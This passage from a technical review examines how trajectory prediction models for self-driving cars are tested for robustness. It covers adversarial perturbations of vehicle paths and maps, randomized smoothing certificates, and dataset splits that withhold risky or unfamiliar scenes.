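In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, an attacker drives near the self-driving car along a slightly altered path. Each position may differ from the original by at most 1 m, which is the space on either side of a 1.7 m wide car in a 3.7 m wide lane. Speed, acceleration and jerk must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. If a change breaks any of these limits, the method shrinks the whole change until it complies. Across ten combinations of models and datasets, the attacks increased the prediction error by about 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane width. In one example, the forecast shows a car changing lanes when it actually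 drives straight on, so the self-driving car brakes and risks being hit from behind.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that limits taken from a dataset are too loose. The highest acceleration in nuScenes is above 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². They also noted that nuScenes gives positions only twice a second, too rarely to estimate acceleration reliably. Their attack alters the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, then calculates the resulting path with a simplified model of a car. It increased the errors of AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on nuScenes by more than 50%. In simulation, it could make a self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

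Training on attacked examples, known as adversarial training, helps against such attacks. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a version of adversarial training combined with extra data improved performance by 46% on attacked inputs and worsened it by 3% on clean ones. As with retraining on sensor faults, a model that withstands attacks like those used in training may still fail against others.

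An attacker could also tamper with the map. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) tested this on nuScenes with four predictors. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as a binary image of 100 by 100 pixels. The attack either changed the values by up to 0.03 or flipped up to 50 of them. PGP and LaPred receive lanes as chains of points, and the attack shifted the points' coordinates by up to 1.0, presumably in metres. The table gives minADE in metres with ten modes.

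| Predictor | Original map | White-box, small changes | White-box, flipped pixels | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | 0.94 | 1.61 | – | 1.26 |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.73 | – | 1.41 |

Zheng and colleagues report average error increases ranging from 29% (LaPred's minADE) to 110% (PGP's minFDE), with each average taken over strong and weak attacks on one model. Individual attacks in the main experiment increased errors by 14% to 131%.

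Tampering with a stored map doesn't change the real road, so the recorded trajectory is still the correct answer. But some of the allowed changes are easy to undo. Rounding would remove a value of 0.03, which has no meaning in a map of zeros and ones. A filter that erases very small features from the image reduced the increase in error to less than 5%, though it might do worse against an attack designed around it. The model's architecture also affects its robustness. LaPred has a layer that first mixes information from neighbouring points along each lane. When Zheng and colleagues removed this layer and retrained the model, the attack's effect on minADE in a small test set grew from 55% to 108%.

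*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2022) altered the shape of the road. A driver would follow the new road, so the recorded future trajectory can no longer serve as ground truth, but researchers can still check whether the forecast stays on the road.

Hagenus and colleagues found that research on robustness relies mostly on displacement errors, which can't show what an attack would do to a self-driving car. A large error may be harmless if the affected car is far away, and a prediction with only a small error may still miss a collision.

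### Changes that a car could drive

The error an attack finds can depend as much on which perturbations are allowed as on the model. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked Trajectron++ under increasingly strict limits on the perturbations. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a simulator, either in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. The model used 1.2 seconds of the turning car's history to produce 100 forecasts of the next 1.2 seconds. The error is the average distance over all 100 forecasts, so it can't be compared with minADE.

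In every attack, each past position had to stay within 0.9 m of the recorded one, which keeps a 1.7 m wide car inside a 3.5 m lane. The table shows the attacks that maximized the average error. All values are means over the 1,024 turns.

| Allowed changes | Error (m) | Largest shift of a past position (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | – | 0.5 |
| Positions | 4.05 | 0.77 | 53.4 |
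| Positions, with limits from the dataset | 3.07 | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.03 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path limited | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

With only the 0.9 m limit, the attack produced paths that no car could drive. They needed an average acceleration of more than five times the force of gravity, and turns with a radius of less than 5 cm. The reason is that acceleration depends on the difference between successive positions, divided by the square of the time step:

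$$a_t \approx \frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Suppose an attack shifts only the middle of three positions, recorded 0.1 s apart, by 0.25 m along the direction of travel. The acceleration calculated from them changes by $2 \times 0.25/0.1^2 = 50$ m/s². With the half-second steps of nuScenes, the same shift changes it by only 2 m/s². A distance limit that keeps accelerations realistic in one dataset can therefore fail to do so in another.

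Such inputs would mislead almost any predictor. If the last position is 0.77 m too far forward, the car seems to have gained 7.7 m/s in a tenth of a second. Extrapolating at the car's apparent speed would give an average error of 5.8 m over the next 1.2 seconds. The 4.05 m error is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in Trajectron++.

The second position attack took its limits from the dataset, using Zhang and colleagues' method, but the accelerations were almost as extreme. Limits based on the simulator data rule out very little because, as Schumann and colleagues point out, the data includes several collisions, with accelerations and turns far outside normal driving.

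Their own attack follows Cao and colleagues in changing what the driver does. At each step, it may alter the acceleration $a$ by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path by up to 0.05 per metre. The total curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a turning radius of 5 m. The speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ then follow from

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t,$$

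and the positions follow from these. An altered acceleration thus affects every later position, and the path stays smooth. The error fell to 1.03 m, a quarter of what the unrestricted attack achieved but still nine times the error on clean data.

### Why the future needs a limit too

Much of the 1.03 m may still not be due to the model because, as with deleted agents, the recorded future may no longer be the correct answer. The attack changes the car's past motion, so at the moment of prediction its position, speed and perhaps heading are different. From there, the car may be unable to follow the recorded path.

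Suppose the attack adds 1.25 m/s² of acceleration throughout the 1.2 seconds of history. The car is then 0.9 m further ahead, just within the limit, and 1.5 m/s faster. If it keeps the extra speed, it will be 2.7 m ahead of the recording after another 1.2 seconds. A model that predicted this perfectly would have an average error of 1.9 m, because the test would compare its forecast with the recorded path, which the altered car would not take. Similarly, if the recorded car turned left but the altered car arrives too fast to turn, the test counts a correct forecast of no turn as an error.

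Schumann and colleagues therefore let the attack alter the car's future as well as its past, and require the whole path to be drivable. The altered future must deviate sideways from the recorded route by less than 0.9 m. They enforce this limit by adding the penalty $-\ln(0.9 - d)$ to the quantity that the search minimizes, where $d$ is the deviation in metres. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9. These constraints limit the search to histories from which the car could still complete roughly the same turn.

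This reduced the error to 0.25 m, about twice the clean error. But the limit applies only to sideways deviation, and the error is still measured against the original recording, so some of it may come from a car that follows the same route slightly early or late.

More importantly, the search failed to find the largest average error. When Schumann and colleagues instead maximized the error at the last time step under the same limits, the average error was higher, at 0.58 m. The drop from 1.03 m to 0.25 m therefore partly reflects a less successful search. With the last-step error as the objective, the limit on the future reduced the average error only from 1.06 m to 0.58 m.

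Schumann and colleagues also tested an attack that hides a collision. The altered future path hits the self-driving car, while the forecasts stay close to those for the original history. More than 70% of the altered paths led to a collision that the model did not predict. Schumann and colleagues consider this a dangerous weakness because little time remains to react. However, when the attack changed acceleration and steering, it shifted past positions by no more than 5 to 7 cm on average. With such similar histories, no predictor could tell from the motion alone which driver was about to cause a crash. The result may therefore reflect how much a driver can change their motion in 1.2 seconds more than a weakness in Trajectron++.

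### How smoothing produces a guarantee

If an attack fails to find a large error, a better search might still find one. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given distance can move the output beyond a stated bound. The most practical method for large neural networks is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and outputs the mean or median of the results. The guarantee applies to this smoothed model, not the original.

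Chiang, Kumar and colleagues developed the median version of smoothing for object detectors in *Detection as Regression* (2020). Let $f(x)$ be one number in a forecast, such as the sideways position of its end point, and let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input coordinate. The smoothed forecast is the median of $f(x+\varepsilon)$.

Suppose 84% of the noisy copies give a value of at most 0.6 m, which makes 0.6 m the 84th percentile. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $\sigma$, the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may leave the region where $f$ is at most 0.6 m. For a region that contains 84% of the original cloud, the loss is greatest if its boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. Such a boundary lies one standard deviation, $\sigma$, from the centre of the original cloud, so the move puts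 the centre on the boundary and leaves half of the cloud inside the region. At least half of the new copies therefore give a value of at most 0.6 m, so the new median can't exceed 0.6 m.

The same argument from below shows that the new median can't be lower than the old 16th percentile. In general, with $q_p(x)$ for the value below which a share $p$ of the outputs lies and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, every change $\delta$ of size at most $R$ satisfies

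$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\; q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x).$$

For a change half the noise scale, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. For a change twice the noise scale, they are roughly the 2nd and 98th. The bounds are narrow if the model gives similar forecasts for all the noisy copies. They hold regardless of how the attacker chose the change or how the model works inside.

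The mean is less suitable than the median because a few extreme outputs can move it a long way, so its bound depends on the full range of possible outputs. Suppose the outputs can lie between −50 m and 50 m and their mean is 0. For a change of size $\sigma$, the bound on the mean is ±34 m, even if nearly all the outputs lie within half a metre of zero. For the same change, the bound on the median is ±0.5 m if the 16th and 84th percentiles are at −0.5 m and 0.5 m.

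The percentiles are estimated from a limited number of copies, so Chiang and colleagues use a more extreme value than the sample percentile. With 100 copies, it takes roughly the 93rd value in ascending order to be 99% sure of covering the true 84th percentile. The resulting certificate therefore holds only with high probability.

### Certified forecasts for pedestrians

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, 2024) applied both versions to pedestrian trajectory predictors. They clipped the forecasts to the range of values seen on the training data to give the mean a finite range. The median still produced much narrower bounds, and they used it in their further experiments.

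The certificates cover changes of up to 0.1 m, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. Each history has nine positions, so this allows a shift of 10 cm in one position or 3.3 cm in all nine. The noise scale ranged from 0.08 to 0.4. The bounds are roughly the 11th and 89th percentiles of the outputs at 0.08, and the 40th and 60th at 0.4. More noise therefore tightens the bounds for a given spread of outputs, but it also blurs the input and makes the forecast less accurate.

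Smoothing with the least noise increased the final error by 1% to 6%, depending on the predictor. One smoothed version of the predictor EqMotion had a final error of 1.14 m, compared with 1.12 m for the original. The farthest point inside the certified bounds was 2.07 m from the ground truth on average. At least one other pedestrian was inside the bounds in 57% of cases, whereas the forecast itself collided with someone in only 10.6%. A certificate gives only an upper limit on the error, and the worst achievable error may be much smaller. These gaps therefore don't show that the models lack robustness, although Bahari and colleagues interpret them that way.

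Removing noise from each copy before passing it to the predictor narrows the bounds. Bahari and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step, which they trained on pedestrian trajectories. At a final error of 1.2 m, it reduced the half-width of the bounds from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. In another comparison, the bounds widened from 0.99 m to 1.21 m when changes were allowed to everyone's history instead of only the focal pedestrian's. A forecast took 0.10 seconds with 100 copies processed in parallel, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original model.

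A narrow bound shows that the forecast is stable, though it may still be wrong. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify accuracy instead. They call a forecast safe if its error is at most a chosen threshold $s$, and count how many noisy copies lead to a safe forecast. If $\underline{p}$ is a cautious estimate of that share and exceeds one half, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

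If 84% of the noisy copies are safe, the radius equals the noise scale, because by the flat-boundary argument a move of that size can reduce the share to 50% at worst. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies remain safe. The method also outputs one representative trajectory, which the theorem does not cover after a change.

*TrajRS* defines safety in two ways. The stricter definition requires essentially all of a model's possible forecasts to be within the threshold, while the other requires only the best of 20 to be within it. The table gives the radii under the stricter definition for one pedestrian from the ETH/UCY data, with a noise scale of 0.3. A dash means the method could not certify the forecast.

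| Smoothed model | Threshold 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | – | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | – | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Trajectron++ and MID (same radii) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The test can't certify a radius above 0.73 m. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies are safe, the cautious estimate of the true safe share is only about 99.2%, which corresponds to a radius of 2.43 noise scales. Trajectron++ and MID may therefore be robust to larger changes than this test can certify. A radius of 0.73 m allows a shift of 26 cm in each of one pedestrian's eight past positions. The allowed shift per position is smaller if neighbours' histories change too, because the theorem limits the combined change to all histories.

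The thresholds allow large errors. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers less than 7 m during the 4.8-second forecast, and an average error of 2 m could place them on the road instead of the pavement. On ETH/UCY, the four original models had average errors of only 0.21 m to 0.29 m when scored on the best of 20 forecasts.

The effect of smoothing on this accuracy varied with the model and the noise level. At the highest noise level, 1.0, MemoNet's error rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m and AgentFormer's from 0.28 m to 0.41 m, while the errors of Trajectron++ and MID fell slightly. At the lowest level, 0.1, AgentFormer's error halved to 0.14 m. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute such gains to how the method groups the many forecasts into 20 clusters and outputs a central trajectory from each. Clustering may also spread the 20 trajectories more evenly over the possible futures, which would improve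 a score that counts only the best one.

They also attacked the original models and compared the results with the certificates for the smoothed ones. Up to the largest perturbation the certificates covered, the share of pedestrians with a certified safe forecast was higher than the share for whom the attack on the original model failed. This is good evidence that smoothing helps, because a certificate guarantees a safe forecast, while an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

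These certificates are a way to test models on recordings, but a car could not compute them while driving, because the safety check requires the true future. Bahari and colleagues' bounds on how far the forecast can move don't require the true future, so a planner could in principle use them on the road.

### Smoothing as a defence for vehicles

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on vehicles but did not compute certificates. They averaged the forecasts for 20 noisy copies of each input and measured the error under attacks limited to trajectories a car could drive. They added the noise either directly to the positions or to the acceleration and steering. They used two datasets, L-GAP, which is the simulator data from the earlier attack study, and rounD, which contains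 recordings of German roundabouts. The table shows the average displacement error in metres for the two settings they describe as consistently helpful, both with the smallest noise scale of 0.25 m.

| Model and dataset | Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | none | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
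| ADAPT, L-GAP | none | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | acceleration and steering | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | none | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| ADAPT, rounD | none | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT, rounD | acceleration and steering | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in every case, though barely for Trajectron++ on L-GAP. Without an attack, smoothing nearly tripled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD, from 0.116 m to 0.341 m, a clear exception to the study's conclusion that accuracy suffers at most marginally. Even the best smoothed version, which also used noise in training, had an error of 0.300 m. The same model had the most to gain from smoothing, since an attack of up to 0.25 m had multiplied its original error by more than 40. When training and testing both used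 noise in acceleration and steering, the error under that attack fell to 0.487 m.

Without smoothing, the effect of an attack also depended heavily on the model. On rounD, attacks of up to 1 m raised ADAPT's error by only 39%. Trajectron++ was far more accurate than ADAPT on clean rounD data but far less accurate under attack, so ranking the two by clean error would have favoured the less robust model.

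For smoothed ADAPT on L-GAP, the error was lower under the 1 m attack than under the 0.25 m attack. That would be impossible if the search had found the true maximum, because every change of up to 0.25 m is also allowed under the 1 m limit. The attack may have been designed against the unsmoothed model, or the search may have got stuck. Either way, a stronger attack could probably raise the smoothed models' errors above these figures. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues leave guarantees to future work.

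### Possible failures and frequent failures

For the same model and the same allowed set, an attack and a certificate limit the worst-case error from opposite sides:

$$\text{error found by search}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in C}\ell\;\le\;\text{certified bound}.$$

A certificate proves that no failure exists within its radius. For road vehicles, published results rarely allow certificates to be compared with the failures that searches find, because the certificates concern pedestrians and much smaller changes. The extra acceleration in the earlier example shifts the car by a distance that grows from zero to 0.9 m. Over 12 positions, the combined Euclidean distance is about 1.5 m, 15 times the radius in Bahari and colleagues' experiments. Their certificates also have to cover many jagged paths that nobody would walk, so the bounds are wider than they would need to be for realistic movements alone.

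Neither method can show how often a failure would occur on the road. An allowed set doesn't assign probabilities to its inputs, so a history that one driver in a billion would produce counts as much as an everyday one. A model that almost never encounters its worst-case input may therefore have a much larger worst-case error than a model that comes close to its worst case every day. Estimating the frequency of failures requires data on how real inputs vary, so some researchers look for difficult scenes in real recordings instead of constructing them.

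## Holding out part of a dataset to create a shift

Researchers can also use the attribute that defines a slice to choose which scenes a model trains on. A model's error on left turns shows how hard they are for it when it has trained on every kind of scene, but if all left turns are removed from the training data, the error shows how well it predicts a manoeuvre it has not trained on. Because all the scenes come from one dataset, splitting the data this way avoids the differences in sensors and labelling that usually come with test data from another organisation.

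Every re-split needs a description of the scenes and a rule for dividing them. Navarro and colleagues write the description as a function $c$, which maps a scene $s$ to a property such as its number of agents, and the rule as a function $f$, which uses $c(s)$ to assign the scene to training or testing.

Researchers who predict pedestrian trajectories have long used such splits. With the ETH/UCY recordings, they often train on all locations but one and test on the remaining one, as Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues note in *STEP* (2025). Their benchmarking software includes ready-made splits by location and by safety-criticality. For vehicles, *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023) compares a random split of the highway dataset highD with a "critical" split, which keeps the most unusual decisions for testing, such as accepting a very small gap or rejecting a large one.

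A company would train a model on all its data before deploying it, so the model in such a test differs from the one on the road. The test therefore evaluates a design and its training method more than a finished product. It is useful if a method that works on the withheld scenes also works on scenes too rare to appear in any dataset, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Clusters of similar roads

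*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023) divided the original Argoverse dataset by road layout. It described each of the dataset's 245,414 samples with 21 features, such as the angle at which the lane bends. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, reduced the 21 numbers to two. The k-means algorithm then grouped the samples into ten clusters, or domains, by assigning each sample to the nearest of ten centres, which it adjusts as it runs.

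Ye and colleagues used seven domains for training (143,202 samples) and validation (35,800 samples), and kept the other three (66,412 samples) only for testing. They call the resulting dataset argoverse-shift. The table gives the minADE, in metres, of five models that forecast the next 3 seconds from 2 seconds of history. It shows each model's result in its original form first, then with the remedy described below.

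| Model | Familiar domains | Withheld domains | Increase | Familiar, with remedy | Withheld, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN + map | 0.63 | 1.97 | 210% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LSTM + map | 2.09 | 2.26 | 8% | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| WIMP | 0.75 | 0.83 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| LaneGCN | 0.72 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HiVT | 0.76 | 0.86 | 12% | 0.78 | 0.79 |

NN + map is a nearest-neighbour method that looks up similar trajectories in the training data, so it fails when there are none. The LSTM has one of the smallest increases in error but is the least accurate model on the withheld domains, so a small increase can just mean that a model was already poor.

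The remedy replaces ordinary coordinates with Frenét coordinates, which measure distance along a lane's centreline and sideways offset from it, so a bend looks like a straight road. This reduced the increase in HiVT's error on unfamiliar domains from 12% to 2%, though its error on familiar domains rose slightly.

It is less clear what the models failed to generalise to. Ye and colleagues conclude that the split works as intended because the domains don't overlap when plotted against each other, but k-means clusters can't overlap in the dimensions used to form them, even if the data has no natural groups. They also don't explain why they withheld these three domains or describe what kind of road each contains. The success of lane-based coordinates suggests that road shape was a large part of the problem, but the test can't show whether roundabouts, sharp bends or something else caused the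 failures.

### The riskiest fifth of the scenes

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, withheld scenes according to risk instead of road shape. They wanted a stand-in for dangerous events, which are rare in recorded traffic. Each agent $i$ in about 170,000 WOMD scenarios received the score

$$S_i = \sum_u w_u \max_t u_t^{(i)} + \sum_{j\neq i}\sum_v w_v \max_t v_t^{(i,j)} .$$

Here $u$ runs over features of the agent's own motion, such as speed and jerk, and $v$ over features of its interaction with another agent $j$, such as the inverse of the time to collision. The weights $w$ come from earlier work. A scene's score is the sum of its agents' scores, with more weight for agents close to one the model has to predict, adjusted for the number of agents.

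A dangerous situation can look harmless in a recording because the driver responded carefully. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary queue 60 m ahead, brakes at about 2 m/s² and stops 5 m behind it. The time to collision never falls below about 2.2 seconds. If the driver had been distracted and kept the same speed, the car would have hit the queue after 4 seconds. Stoler and colleagues therefore calculated a second score for each agent, assuming it continues along its lane at constant speed while the others follow their recorded paths, and used the higher of the two scores.

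Stoler and colleagues used the highest-scoring fifth of scenes as the test set. For comparison, they also made a random split and one based on Ye and colleagues' clustering. The table gives results for MTR on validation and test data. The collision rate is the average number of other agents whose recorded paths a predicted trajectory hits. The last column gives the same average for the recorded trajectories.

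| Split | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | MTR's collision rate | Recorded collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 / 0.73 | 1.58 / 1.59 | 0.062 / 0.061 | 0.008 / 0.009 |
| Clusters | 0.69 / 0.71 | 1.50 / 1.55 | 0.060 / 0.051 | 0.009 / 0.007 |
| Risk score | 0.72 / 0.74 | 1.59 / 1.59 | 0.044 / 0.100 | 0.005 / 0.017 |

With the risk-based split, MTR's displacement errors barely changed, but its collision rate more than doubled. The collision rate of the recorded trajectories more than tripled, from 0.005 on the other scenes to 0.017 on the withheld ones, and even a perfect predictor would have these rates. Few of the recorded collisions can be real crashes, so they are probably close passes that the measure counts as collisions.

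Subtracting these rates from MTR's leaves 0.083 and 0.039, so its excess also doubled. Its displacement errors stayed the same, so this doesn't necessarily mean that MTR predicted worse. A forecast that is half a metre off is more likely to hit another agent in a tight or crowded scene than on an empty road, so errors of a similar size probably hit more agents.

The constant-speed calculation made a modest difference. When Stoler and colleagues ranked scenes only by what actually happened, MTR's collision rate rose from 0.041 to 0.088. With the full method, it rose from 0.044 to 0.100. They take the larger rise to confirm that the calculation finds hidden risks, but the calculation could also be selecting scenes where agents are close together, which raises the collision rate for any predictor.

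As a remedy, Stoler and colleagues gave risky agents more weight in training, supplied the constant-speed score as an input and rewarded the model for preferring modes without collisions. This reduced MTR's collision rate on the withheld scenes by 14%, to 0.086, but raised its minADE there from 0.74 m to 0.89 m. The collision rate on familiar scenes fell by about as much (16%), so the remedy made forecasts avoid other agents in general and did not close the gap between the two sets. Frenét coordinates, which had worked well on argoverse-shift, lowered the rate on the withheld scenes only to 0.099, which suggests that a remedy for one shift may do almost nothing for another. Stoler and colleagues suspect the coordinates helped so little because pedestrians and cyclists often don't follow lanes, and lane-following forecasts can still collide at junctions.

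### New combinations and new contexts

A single risk score mixes many properties, so a poor result doesn't show which one the model could not handle. *LongComp*, by Stoler and colleagues, therefore describes each agent with two separate contexts, both based only on the observed history. The ego context covers the agent's own motion, its lane and nearby traffic controls, and the social context covers the positions and movements of the agents around it.

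They sampled about 500,000 agent trajectories from WOMD and trained networks to compress each description from hundreds of numbers to 16. They used separate networks for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. K-means then grouped the compressed descriptions into eleven ego contexts and eleven social contexts, giving 121 possible combinations.

For the open-world test, Stoler and colleagues chose the ego and social contexts with the highest average Kalman difficulty and withheld every agent in them from training. For the closed-world test, they started the same way but returned half of each withheld context's combinations to the training data. Suppose one ego context is a fast approach to a junction and one social context is traffic crossing from the left. In the open-world test, the training data may contain no fast approaches. In the closed-world test, it may contain fast approaches without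 crossing traffic and slow approaches with it, but no fast approaches with crossing traffic.

The table gives the errors in metres of MTR, which Stoler and colleagues shrank to 2.5 million parameters.

| Test | Agents | minADE | minFDE | brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations | familiar | 2.11 | 4.63 | 5.12 |
| New combinations | withheld | 2.11 | 4.99 | 5.47 |
| New contexts | familiar | 1.97 | 4.33 | 4.82 |
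| New contexts | withheld | 2.12 | 5.15 | 5.65 |

Averaged over the three measures, errors rose by 5.0% for new combinations and 14.7% for new contexts. These averages count the final error (minFDE) almost twice, because it makes up most of brier-minFDE. For new combinations, minADE did not rise noticeably.

Stoler and colleagues attribute the larger rise in error for new contexts to the design of the test. However, minFDE on withheld agents is nearly the same in both tests, at 5.15 m for new contexts and 4.99 m in the other test. The minFDE on familiar agents differs more, at 4.33 m and 4.63 m respectively, and accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two gaps. One likely reason is that returning half of the combinations also puts more agents from difficult contexts into the familiar set.

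The proposed remedy adds small network modules that the model combines differently for each agent, and trains the model to predict Kalman difficulty as a side task. The reported rises in error on withheld agents fall to 2.8% and 11.5%, but these are measured against the original model's error on familiar agents. Measured against the improved model's own error on familiar agents, the rises are about 7.2% and 12.8%. The remedy made forecasts for withheld agents slightly more accurate, with minFDE falling from 4.99 m to 4.84 m for new combinations, but in that test it helped familiar agents even more, so the gap grew.

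Training and testing also overlap to some extent, because *LongComp* splits the data by agent, not by scene. A withheld agent's scene can still appear in training with a different focal agent. The model may then have seen the same stretch of road, and even the withheld agent as part of the surrounding traffic.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

A model may do badly on withheld scenes because it never trained on anything like them, or because such scenes are hard for any model. Three errors are enough to tell these apart:

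- $A$ is the error of a model trained without the hard scenes and tested on them.
- $B$ is the error of a model trained on a random selection of all scenes (a uniform split) and tested on the same hard scenes.
- $C$ is the error of that uniform model on a random test set.

The total difference then splits into two parts:

$$A - C = \underbrace{(A - B)}_{\text{novelty}} + \underbrace{(B - C)}_{\text{difficulty}} .$$

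$A$ and $B$ use the same test scenes, so any difference between them comes from training. Ordinary slicing measures only $B - C$, which comes from the scenes because $B$ and $C$ use the same model.

Suppose a fifth of all scenes are hard, and a uniform model has an error of 1.8 m on them and 0.8 m on the rest, so its overall error $C$ is 1.0 m. A model trained without hard scenes has an error of 2.1 m on them, which is 1.1 m more than $C$. Novelty accounts for 0.3 m of this difference and difficulty for 0.8 m. If a study instead compares the second model's 2.1 m with its own error on familiar scenes, perhaps also 0.8 m, the gap is 1.3 m, more than four times the effect of novelty.

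If a model does badly on the held-out scenes mainly because they are new to it, recording more scenes of that kind should help. If it does badly mainly because the scenes are hard, it will still do badly after training on them, and improving its inputs or design may help more.

Difficulty alone can raise error substantially. Ding and Zhao (2024), in *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, estimated how rare each trajectory is before giving it to any predictor. Errors on the 5% they selected were up to 108% above the dataset's average, even though these trajectories were not withheld from training. They included sudden braking and cancelled lane changes. The selection relied partly on the complete trajectories, so some of the extra error comes from picking surprising outcomes.

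The same problem arises outside driving. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts in several fields, uses the example of a model that detects wheat heads in photographs. In some regions wheat grows more densely, so the heads are harder to tell apart. A model trained elsewhere would do worse there, but a model trained on local photographs might too. *WILDS* therefore recommends also measuring the ordinary error on the test distribution. The most practical method it gives is to train a second model on a mixture of both distributions and score it on the shifted data, which gives $B$. The new training examples replace old ones, which keeps the comparison fair by leaving the training set about the same size.

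None of the three re-splitting studies reports $B$, as the table shows.

| Study | Same model on familiar scenes | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stoler and colleagues, *SafeShift* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stoler and colleagues, *LongComp* | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ding and Zhao | no | no | yes | yes |

Computing $B$ for *SafeShift* would have required no further training. The random test set has about 35,000 scenarios, of which roughly 7,000 should belong to the riskiest fifth. Averaging the uniform model's results over those 7,000 would give $B$.

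### Estimating the missing number

The published averages for *SafeShift* still allow a rough check. If withholding the risky scenes had made no difference to MTR, its collision rates on the two groups, weighted by their size, should add up to the uniform model's rate. The weighted sum is

$$0.2 \times 0.100 + 0.8 \times 0.044 = 0.055,$$

while the uniform model had a rate of 0.061. Over the full range of scenes, the model that had never trained on risky ones was therefore no more prone to predicted collisions. For novelty to have raised the rate at all, $B$ would have to be below 0.100, and the uniform model would then need a rate above 0.051 on the less risky scenes. That is possible, since the other model trained only on less risky scenes and may be better at them, but its rate there was just 0.044.

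The check is approximate because Stoler and colleagues average their results over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the two groups of scenes may not have weights of exactly 20% and 80%. It still suggests that most of the rise from 0.044 to 0.100 is due to difficulty. The same calculation for minADE gives 0.724 m, compared with 0.73 m for the uniform model, so it shows no effect of novelty either.

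*LongComp* has no uniform model, but its design partly makes up for this. In both tests, the withheld agents' Kalman difficulty is about 20% higher than the familiar agents'. Kalman difficulty therefore can't explain why the gap is larger for new contexts than for new combinations, though it can still contribute to both gaps.

The second feature reduces that contribution. Stoler and colleagues average the errors within each class of Kalman difficulty, then weight the classes equally. Suppose a model's error is 1 m on easy agents, 3 m on medium ones and 5 m on hard ones, in both familiar and new contexts. If the familiar set is 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the plain average is 1.5 m. If the withheld set is 60% easy, 25% medium and 15% hard, the plain average is 2.1 m, a 40% increase that could be mistaken for an effect of novelty. The equally weighted average is 3 m for both sets, which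 correctly shows no such effect.

Stratification can't correct for differences within a class. In the medium class, the withheld agents could mostly be near the upper limit of difficulty and the familiar ones near the lower. Kalman difficulty is also an imperfect measure of how hard an agent's path is for a neural network to predict. The rises of 5.0% and 14.7% are probably closer to the effect of novelty than unadjusted figures would be, but they may still partly reflect differences in difficulty.

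Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a more general way to divide a loss of accuracy when only one trained model is available. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be its expected error on input $x$ under the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. They introduce a shared distribution $S$, concentrated on inputs that are common in both, and write the total change as

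$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

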